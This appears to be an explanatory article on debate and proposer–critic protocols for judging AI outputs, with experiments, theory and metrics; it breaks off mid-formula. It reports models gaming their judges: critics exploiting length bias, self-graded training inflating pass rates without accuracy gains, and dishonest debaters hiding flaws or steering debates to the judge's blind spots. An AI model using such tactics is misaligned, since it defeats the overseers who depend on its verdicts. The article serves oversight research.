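# Judging AI outputs with a proposer and a critic: how two-player evaluation works and whether its verdicts stay reliable

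## How a two-player evaluation works

A two-player evaluation is a way to grade an AI model's output without an answer key. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A second model, the critic, examines the answer and argues about its faults. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is good. The judge may be less capable than both players. The hope is that checking an objection takes less skill than finding it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game of this kind for AI systems in 2018 and called it debate.

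Developers use large language models to grade other models' work because human graders are slow and expensive. Usually the judge works alone. Its error rate on one batch of outputs may be a poor guide to its error rate on the next, especially if the next batch comes from a better model or from one that has learned what the judge rates highly. Only experiments can show whether a critic keeps the verdict informative under those conditions, and the answer depends a good deal on the rules of the evaluation.

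### One problem, from answer to reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes several complete exchanges from experiments at Google DeepMind. Both players, whom the researchers call Alice and Bob, are copies of one Gemini model, and the judge is a smaller Gemini model. One exchange is about a math problem with two numbers, x and y, where y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. Their sum can be written as a fraction in lowest terms, and the task is to add its numerator and denominator.

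The proposer takes logarithms, substitutes, and finds x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. The sum is 448/81, so the answer is 448 + 81 = 529, which is right. The proposer does its rough work in a section that neither the critic nor the judge can see.

The critic receives the question and the visible solution. Here it names no error, but asks the judge to look hard at a passage in which the proposer works out where the function (ln t)/t rises and falls. This is an odd bluff, because the value of x follows from the substitution whether or not that passage is sound. The proposer replies that the function's derivative is standard and that the rest follows from the derivative's sign. The researchers had weakened the judge by forbidding private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. It confirms the result, finds no valid challenge in the critique and rules for the proposer.

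The researchers turn the ruling into a number by running the judge eight times on the same transcript. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 - r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge is reference-free, meaning it is never given the correct answer. The researchers have the correct answers (the ground truth), but in these games they use them only to audit the verdicts.

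In a second exchange, a good critique helps the judge reject a wrong answer. The task is to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add to 8. The proposer derives a lower bound of about 3.62 for one of the sums, assumes the sum can reach it, and arrives at a minimum of about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, objects that the sum cannot reach the bound because a cubic equation that needs three positive roots has only one real root there. The judge confirms this by comparing coefficients. It then tries several times to find the true minimum (22√11 - 57, or about 15.97) and fails, but still correctly rejects the proposer's answer.

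The judge is instructed to decide whether the final answer is correct, but a flawed derivation can end in a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge may therefore have to solve the problem itself, which removes part of the advantage a critic should bring.

### The ladder of protocols

Researchers study these games by adding one component at a time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call the resulting series a ladder in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The table shows the common form of each rung, with debate between assigned sides added in the last row.

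| Protocol | What the judge reads | Who speaks last | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Question and answer | Proposer | r to the proposer |
| Consultancy | Question, answer, and one model's case for it | Consultant | r to the consultant |
| Proposer and critic | Question, answer, critique | Critic | r to the proposer, 1 - r to the critic |
| Proposer and critic with rebuttal | Question, answer, critique, rebuttal | Proposer | r to the proposer for both of its turns, 1 - r to the critic |
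| Debate with assigned sides | Question, two candidate answers, a case for each | Neither: both speak at once | A win for the debater whose answer the judge picks |

With a judge alone, no one argues against a confident mistake. In another of the DeepMind transcripts, a boss drops nine letters one by one on a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. The solver knows only that letter 8 is done by lunch and must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and goes first, and answered 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. The judge retraced the proposer's steps, repeated its assumption and accepted the answer.

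In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and no one argues against it. It comes in two versions, which give very different baselines. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant an answer to defend and run each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant then scores exactly 50%. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it prefers, so the same judge scores whatever the consultant scores, perhaps 90% on easy material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both versions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and conceded that the assigned version is probably a weak baseline. A report that debate outperforms consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

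Adding a critic changes the incentives as well as the information. When the answer is correct, a critic whose payoff is 1 - r can gain only by misleading the judge. One of the prompts in the 2026 DeepMind experiments casts the critic as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, but the critic earns nothing for doing so. Elasky and colleagues removed this conflict from their protocol. Their critic decides whether it agrees with the answer before any speeches begin, keeps to that position, and can win alongside the proposer. Both players then speak simultaneously for two rounds, so neither alone has the last word, but an accusation first made in the second round goes unanswered.

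The order of speech matters most in games with alternating turns. A critic who speaks last can make a false claim that nobody corrects. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer, but then the proposer speaks last, and it has an interest in defending its original solution whether or not it is correct.

In debate with assigned sides, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, though a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and the researchers repeated each judgement with the debaters in the opposite order because model judges favour certain positions. Much of what a debater contributes in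 this design is evidence that the judge lacks, whereas in the mathematics problems above the judge could see the whole question and lacked only skill. Kenton and colleagues covered both situations in their 2024 study and also tried an intermediate form, open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would itself have given and the other must oppose it.

### Discussion that ends in a vote

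"Debate" also refers to a different practice, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which several copies of a model answer independently, then each reads some or all of the others' answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. There is no judge to weigh the arguments, and participants are not rewarded for exposing faults.

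In tests by Choi and colleagues, discussion added little. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. The best form of discussion among five copies reached 73.8%, while a vote among the same five without discussion reached 76.9%. Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which each participant keeps a tally for every possible answer, picks an answer with probability proportional to its tally, and adds a mark for every reply it receives. The expected share of marks on the correct answer then stays constant from round to round (a martingale), because participants add marks for right and wrong answers alike.

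The theorem applies only when participants count one another's answers without testing the reasoning behind them, though it is sometimes taken as a verdict on debate in general. It doesn't cover a proposer–critic game, where the judge's whole task is to test that reasoning. Such a game can still fail, but for other reasons.

### A score or a reward

A verdict can be used to score how good a model is. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a mathematics benchmark for eight language models. Each model writes questions and proposes answers to them, and the other models attack those answers. If any attack succeeds, the question is dropped. Another model then attempts each surviving question, and the model that wrote the question can accept the attempt or allege a specific error. A panel of uninvolved models rules on the allegation, and a person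 decides if the panel is not unanimous.

The answer counts as correct if the adjudicators uphold no objection. From the wins and losses, Marro and colleagues estimate a strength β for each answering model and a difficulty θ for each question, so that the chance of a win is 1/(1 + e^-(β - θ)), and they rank the models by strength. They acknowledge that an upheld objection shows the answer is wrong if the adjudicators are sound, but that the absence of one shows only that these critics, within this budget, found nothing the adjudicators would uphold.

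The other use of a verdict is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs and training shifts it towards those with higher rewards. The method is called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) when the reward comes from an AI judge's verdict, and RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards) when it comes from a checker that has the correct answer. Two-player training is a form of RLAIF in which copies of one model usually fill both roles and learn from the outcomes (self-play), while the judge is not trained (a frozen judge).

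An error in a score only misreports the model's performance, but when the verdict is used as a training reward, the error changes the model itself. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that the faulty reasoning behind the answer was fine, while rejecting a right answer only withholds some encouragement. Errors in rewards are also harder to correct. If a judge's error rates are known, a statistician can correct an average over a thousand verdicts, but this doesn't reveal which verdicts were wrong, and the reward for each answer has to be right.

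### The judge as a classifier

Researchers measure how good the verdicts are by treating the judge as a classifier that sorts answers into right and wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect judge has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. If the two rates are equal, the verdict carries no information about correctness, however high or low they are.

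The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, summarizes the judge's sorting in one number. It multiplies the gap between the two rates by a factor calculated from how many answers are right, how many are wrong, how many the judge accepts and how many it rejects.

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{right} \times \text{wrong}}{\text{accepted} \times \text{rejected}}}$$

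It equals 1 for perfect agreement with the ground truth and 0 for chance. Elasky and colleagues instead report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for the verdict "wrong". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the answers given that verdict deserve it, and how many of the answers that deserve it receive it. Because macro-F1 averages the two scores, a judge cannot score well by giving every answer the same verdict.

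Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The first row of the table shows the outcome. The other two rows change only the judge's error rates.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total passed | Share of passed answers that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 270 | 140 | 410 | 66% | 0.65 |
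| False-positive rate rises to 60% | 270 | 420 | 690 | 39% | 0.30 |
| True-positive rate falls to 40% | 120 | 140 | 260 | 46% | 0.21 |

Anyone who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 41% to 69% between the first row and the second, and might take that for an improvement. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which somebody has persuaded the judge to reject good work. MCC falls in both cases, which is one reason Kenton and colleagues chose it for their training experiments. But MCC also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the judge in the first row kept the same error rates while the model improved until 900 of its 1,000 answers were right, MCC would fall from 0.65 to 0.56. A modest decline in MCC during successful training therefore doesn't prove that the judge has got worse, so it is worth checking the two error rates as well.

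Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic that connects the pass rate to true accuracy:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 - accuracy) × false-positive rate

In the example, the pass rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Anyone who has estimated the two rates on a sample with human labels can reverse the formula by subtracting the false-positive rate from the pass rate and dividing the result by the difference between the two rates. Here, (0.41 - 0.20)/0.70 gives the true 30%.

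The correction can mislead when it applies error rates measured on old outputs to new ones. For the second row, it gives (0.69 - 0.20)/0.70, or 70%, for a model that is right 30% of the time. That is slightly worse than the raw pass rate, yet it looks more statistically rigorous. Lee and colleagues prove that their correction still holds when the test material changes, provided that the verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. The judge's error rates must then be the same whichever model wrote the answers.

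Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition and found a case where it clearly fails. The same judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler computed the gap between each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (Youden's J) for each model. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had gaps of 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models, which are close enough, but on biology questions the gaps were 0.18 and 0.53. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch. In one biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate favoured the worse model with high confidence.

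Ordinary differences between two models' answers were enough to produce that study's result. No player was trying to fool the judge, and neither model had been trained against it.

### Four shifts that can spoil a verdict

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a judge's input into questions and responses, each drawn from its own distribution, so either can change while the other stays the same. A two-player game adds a third part, the arguments. This gives four kinds of distribution shift, with one in the questions, one in the arguments, and two in the responses, which can change for two different reasons.

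Outputs can be optimised against the judge itself, either by training on its verdicts or, with similar effect, by drawing a hundred answers and keeping the one it rates highest. Both methods select answers the judge mistakenly rates highly along with good ones, and these mistakes matter more as the selection (the optimisation pressure) gets stronger. Winning approval by exploiting such mistakes is called judge hacking. It produces the rising pass rate and falling MCC in the second row of the table.

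Outputs can also come from stronger models that have had no earlier contact with the judge, and these models may make kinds of errors that the judge does not recognise. Singh and colleagues simulate this by fine-tuning judges on responses from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard mathematics problems per attempt, and then testing the judges on responses from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

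Even if the models stay the same, a judge with known error rates on competition mathematics may have quite different rates on legal questions or research plans. Some new tasks have no answer key, so nobody can measure the judge's error rates on them.

The last shift occurs only in games with an opponent. If the critic is trained too, its arguments drift away from those on which the researchers tested the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Winning that often means persuading the judge to reject correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Training a critic may therefore help defend against a proposer that exploits the judge, but the critic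 can also learn to exploit the judge.

In self-play, several of these shifts happen at once. The same training steps improve the answers, select them by verdict and make the critic's rhetoric more persuasive, so we cannot tell from a falling MCC which change caused it. One way to narrow this down is to save copies of the model during training and have the judge read late answers alongside critiques from an early copy. If the judge's accuracy recovers, the change in the critic is the likely cause.

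## What theory promises and what it assumes

The case for adding a critic starts from the argument in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debate is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If an opponent can expose a flaw in every false claim, and every attack on a true claim has an answer, then honesty wins when both players choose their best moves.

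In one example, two players answer a question about where to go on vacation. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first player points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and prefers it again when the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The players follow one line of argument until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. A player who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Both players may give the same answer at the start, so neither is forced to defend a falsehood, as can happen in a debate with assigned sides.

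### A small game tree

A single line of argument can be enough because the players choose it from a tree of possible arguments. Suppose the proposer opens, the critic replies and the proposer responds, with two options at each turn. This gives eight possible exchanges, and the judge can only accept or reject a finished one.

| Opening | Critic's reply | Verdict after rejoinder 1 | Verdict after rejoinder 2 | Can the proposer still win? |
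|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Accept | Reject | Yes |
| A | 2 | Reject | Reject | No |
| B | 1 | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| B | 2 | Accept | Reject | Yes |

Opening A fails because the critic can choose reply 2. Opening B succeeds because the proposer has a winning rejoinder to either reply. The judge accepts only three of the eight exchanges, so random play would usually end in rejection, but a perfect proposer always wins. When both players are perfect, the judge reads only one of the eight exchanges, but the verdict still depends on the whole tree.

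The proposer's claim holds if there is an opening such that, for every reply, there is a rejoinder that the judge accepts. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. In the next table, H is the judge, q is the question, and x and y are the players' moves. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

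| Who moves | What the verdict settles under perfect play | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| Proposer | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
| Proposer, then critic | There is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Both in turn, for polynomially many moves | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … | PSPACE |

The second row describes a judge working alone to check a proposed answer. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

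Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes, which is easy to follow with small numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the proposer claims seven. It must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Say it claims four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. The critic picks the upper half. The proposer now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the critic picks 12 to 15. The proposer claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15, and the critic picks 14 to 15. The proposer has to name a prime there and says 15, so the judge checks that 15 is divisible by 3 and rules against the proposer.

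The judge has done a few additions and tested one number instead of sixteen. Doubling the range adds only one round. If the proposer had said six, it could have given true counts in every round, and the critic would have had no false count to attack.

### What the argument takes for granted

The players in this game must do far more computation than the judge. The proposer must know the number of primes in every range it names, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. Their theorem assumes both players have unlimited computing power. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE.

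The argument also depends on both players being close to perfect and about equally strong. A much stronger proposer could tell lies that its critic cannot refute. Self-play helps keep the players equal because both are copies of one model, though the speaking order may still favor one of them. Even near-perfect play may not be enough. Irving and colleagues hope that players close to the equilibrium would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but they call this hope far from a solid argument.

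Finally, the judge must be right about the last small step. Suppose the judge in the first table gets just one of its eight verdicts wrong, rejecting the exchange of opening B, reply 2 and rejoinder 1. A skilled critic will look for this error and can then answer B with reply 2 every time, so the proposer loses even though its claim is true.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest proposer can win even if the judge makes no mistakes, provided it hides its error well enough. Suppose x is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The proposer claims that x is prime and defends the claim by dividing the numbers below x into ten intervals and asserting that none of them contains a factor.

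Both players can run the test, so both know that at least one of the ten assertions is false, but neither can tell which. If the critic picks an interval at random, it will probably pick one without a factor. Even if it picks one with a factor, the proposer divides that interval into ten more. If only one of the ten assertions is false at each level, a critic who guesses through six levels finds the flaw about once in a million debates. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had come up in experiments. In this example the critic could show the judge the result of the test, if the rules allowed it. On other questions the critic may have good reason to think an argument is wrong but no independent test to prove it.

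*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the proposer write out its whole argument in advance. The critic names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player then needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For instance, a model could draft a long contract, and a person would read only a few disputed sentences.

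They extend the result to questions on which people disagree. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. It must also state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares their answers with the 75%. Small misjudgements can add up over a long argument, so the number of raters needed grows with the square of a constant K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. Even with K fixed at 1, the numbers in the published protocol work out to roughly 20 million human answers for one disputed step. Proofs of this kind are about how the required work grows, and their constants are often far larger than a practical version would need.

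This repair requires the argument to exist in full, in a form that people could check if they had enough time. It also requires the players to predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be right. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the players unfold step by step, but change the critic's job. The critic no longer has to find the flaw. It only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer must show that an estimate is wrong. A debate runs as follows:

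1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic states how likely it thinks each possible answer is.
2. The proposer breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the critic gives probabilities for them.
3. The proposer picks one subclaim to examine further and may bet that the critic's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The players repeat the last two steps on that subclaim. In the final round a person judges one small claim, and the rules compare this verdict with the critic's last estimate.

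In each round, the proposer gains in proportion to the critic's error if the proposer correctly named the direction of that error. Before the final round, the error is measured by checking whether the critic's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one.

In the example of the large number, the critic can give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Any interval the proposer chooses most likely contains none, so the critic is off by only 0.1. At the next level, the critic's error is about 0.01. The proposer gains almost nothing because it can't locate the flaw either.

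Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest proposer there is a critic that wins on average while using only moderately more computation. But the computation needed grows steeply with q, the number of subclaims per round, because the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest proposer is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The argument is stable when ρ is small. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly,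 which invalidated its main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 fixed the theorem.

This protocol is poorly suited to mathematical proofs. If a conclusion depends on all q steps being right, then ρ equals q, and the protocol does no better than guessing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and this kind of debate for less exact evidence. Much of the training research uses mathematics because its answers are easy to grade. When the proposer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them for safety, even if they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

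### Learning from verdicts alone

All of these results concern players who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether players can learn both how the judge decides and which answers are right from the verdicts. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives an answer, the players exchange a fixed number of arguments, and both see the verdict but are not told the correct answer. They know only a set of ways the judge might decide, one of which the judge actually uses. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

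Lechner and colleagues first show that rewarding the critic for winning can be a poor objective. The proposer may have an unanswerable argument in every round, in which case every critic loses every round. Rating critics by their worst case therefore ranks them all equal, including one that always supports the proposer. In one example, such a critic lets wrong answers persist in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. They propose counting only the losses the critic could have avoided, which they call its regret. In the same example, players who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

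Even then, players who compete can do worse than players who cooperate. In another example, the judge announces the correct answer to one special question whatever the players argue. The answer to every other question is 0, but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge, and nothing it learns on one question helps with the next. In the worst case it loses half of these rounds. A proposer that also guesses at random on the special question has the same worst case, so it still counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every time, this proposer is wrong half the time, while two players who cooperate to learn the answer are wrong at most once.

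Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating players deserves more attention. But the example doesn't show that competing players must fail. A competing proposer could remember the verdict on the special question, and it would then also be wrong at most once, with the same worst-case loss. The theorem shows only that players can be optimal by this standard without learning the answers.

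Lechner and colleagues prove that when a judge is unreliable, some problems force even cooperating players to make on the order of d times k mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes the best players make when every verdict is sound and k is the number of corrupted verdicts. Their construction has a single yes-or-no question and 4d possible arguments. If the true answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, the judge says yes only when one of the players uses the single winning argument.

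With d = 5 there are 20 arguments. The two players can try two per round, so trying them all takes ten rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no, they make five mistakes in that time. If an adversary turns the first ten yes verdicts into no, the players must try each argument eleven times to be sure, which takes 110 rounds and leads to 55 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can average much fewer than 50 mistakes in this case.

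In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, the number of mistakes is about k plus terms that grow more slowly. With the same numbers and ignoring constant factors, that is about 22. The gap widens as d and k grow. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average for any problem in their model, so d × k is the right order of magnitude.

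Over the first 200 rounds of this example, 5% of the verdicts are corrupted and the players are wrong about a quarter of the time. These figures don't predict how trained language models would perform, because the adversary corrupts exactly the verdicts that would have revealed the answer. Random errors at the same rate would rarely hide the winning argument twice. A pretrained model also starts with considerable knowledge of which answers are right, while these players have only the verdicts. Still, the theorem rules out any general guarantee that players will make few errors whenever the judge does. A frozen judge's errors are also not random, since it may repeat the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of argument.

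### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

A hint of this danger appeared in Irving and colleagues' only machine-learning experiment in 2018. Two players argued about a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see, revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge was a small image classifier that the researchers had trained on random pixels and then frozen. The players were untrained and chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest player beat the liar on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it didn't.

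Debate clearly helped this judge, but it also changed which digits the judge got wrong. Its errors on random pixels were scattered over the digits, while the successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8, because the players could reveal only bright pixels and an honest player could not point to a gap in the 8.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, proposes a protocol meant to tolerate such errors. The critic may overrule the judge on a small share ε of questions, so the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. In the first table above, a critic who could overrule one verdict would defeat opening B. As with the stability condition, some true claims lose because the only argument for them is fragile.

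It is hard to decide which questions the share should cover. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but trained players can lead every debate to questions within that 1%. Researchers can read the transcripts to see which questions the players reach, but they still have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong on them. In the comments below the post, a reader asks how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample.

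Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analyse the same weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest players win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They also argue that average accuracy is not enough, because the judge has to withstand whatever claims an adversary can reach. Human judges make systematic errors too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 62% of 196 trials.

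Voudouris and his co-authors suggest juries as a partial remedy. In a talk on the same subject, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explained that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias. For example, if each of seven jurors is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 87% of the time. On a question where a shared bias leaves each juror 40% likely to be right, the majority is right 29% of the time. Players who can choose where the debate ends have an incentive to steer it toward such questions. A jury therefore needs members with different biases, which is hard to arrange with copies of one model. Carro and colleagues have since tried several kinds of jury, with mixed results.

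### From equilibrium to training

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what else is needed for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Its argument rests on four claims: training has made the model good at debate, a model good at debate is mostly honest, the model will stay honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. To support the claims about honesty in training, the sketch calls for a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the model explores enough strategies. Continued training after deployment is meant to keep the model honest. The sketch limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a single mistake does little harm.

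None of the theorems about optimal play shows that training will find it. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, for example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a successful critic using a procedure that, as they point out, nobody can run, because each step needs correct answers that only exponential computing power can supply. The resulting critic is small enough to be practical, so they prove that a good critic exists but don't give a way to train it.

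The training signal may also be weak. Their theorem guarantees an honest proposer an advantage of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which noise could easily hide. Their equilibrium also requires a critic that has fully adapted to the current proposer, but in self-play both players usually change together.

Irving and colleagues worried that self-play might cycle. Once both players learned to be honest, the critic would get no more practice at exposing lies and forget how, so lying would work again for a while. They suggested training against a pool of earlier opponents, but knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at the equilibrium. They also noted that when only winning counts, a player who expects to lose has reason to risk a misleading argument. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues,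 the judge's agreement with the ground truth declined during debate training, and when the judge was weakened, a rebuttal recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

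## What happens when a model is optimised against a judge alone

A critic is worth adding only if the verdicts stay more informative than a lone judge's. Several researchers have measured how far a lone judge's verdicts drift from the truth when a model is optimised against that judge, and which changes to the judge limit the drift.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of what happens when a model is optimised against a judge. The judges were reward models, which learn to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given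 by the large model peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

When the method was to draw many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the large model's score followed the curve d(α - βd), where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the judge's errors reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models gave better results, but making the language model five times larger hardly moved the peak.

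*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the corresponding curve for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But an imperfect judge does not always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a judge scores every output one point too high, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favour the same outputs as the optimisation does.

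### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge whose errors do this. Zhou calls the procedure self-play, but it has no adversary: one model writes answers and grades them itself. The models were Qwen3 models of various sizes, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One round of training ran as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
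2. The same model graded each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct solution, and an answer passed if it scored at least 0.5.
3. Zhou paired answers that passed with answers to the same question that failed, and trained the model to prefer the first kind. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Zhou measured the damage with a "hidden-anchor audit", in which a program compared each final answer with the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the result. Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and requiring only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. This kept accuracy low, so the model produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

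After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. The share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

When Zhou had the original model grade the answers on a smaller set of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the judge becoming more lenient cannot fully explain the increase. The wrong answers that passed had become shorter on average and were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

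To test whether DPO itself caused the inflation, Zhou ran an oracle control that kept the algorithm and the data the same but used the answer key, not the judge, to choose the preferred answers. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval.

Training against a judge does not always go this way. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Selection without training can also widen the gap. On programming problems, Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs per problem and keep one that it rated as correct. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with sixteen, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests barely changed (27% to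 29%). Kenton and colleagues' single-player baseline also earned rising rewards during training while its accuracy fell.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives the size of the gap by splitting the pass rate into right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted, then subtracting accuracy:

gap = (1 - accuracy) × false-positive rate - accuracy × (1 - true-positive rate)

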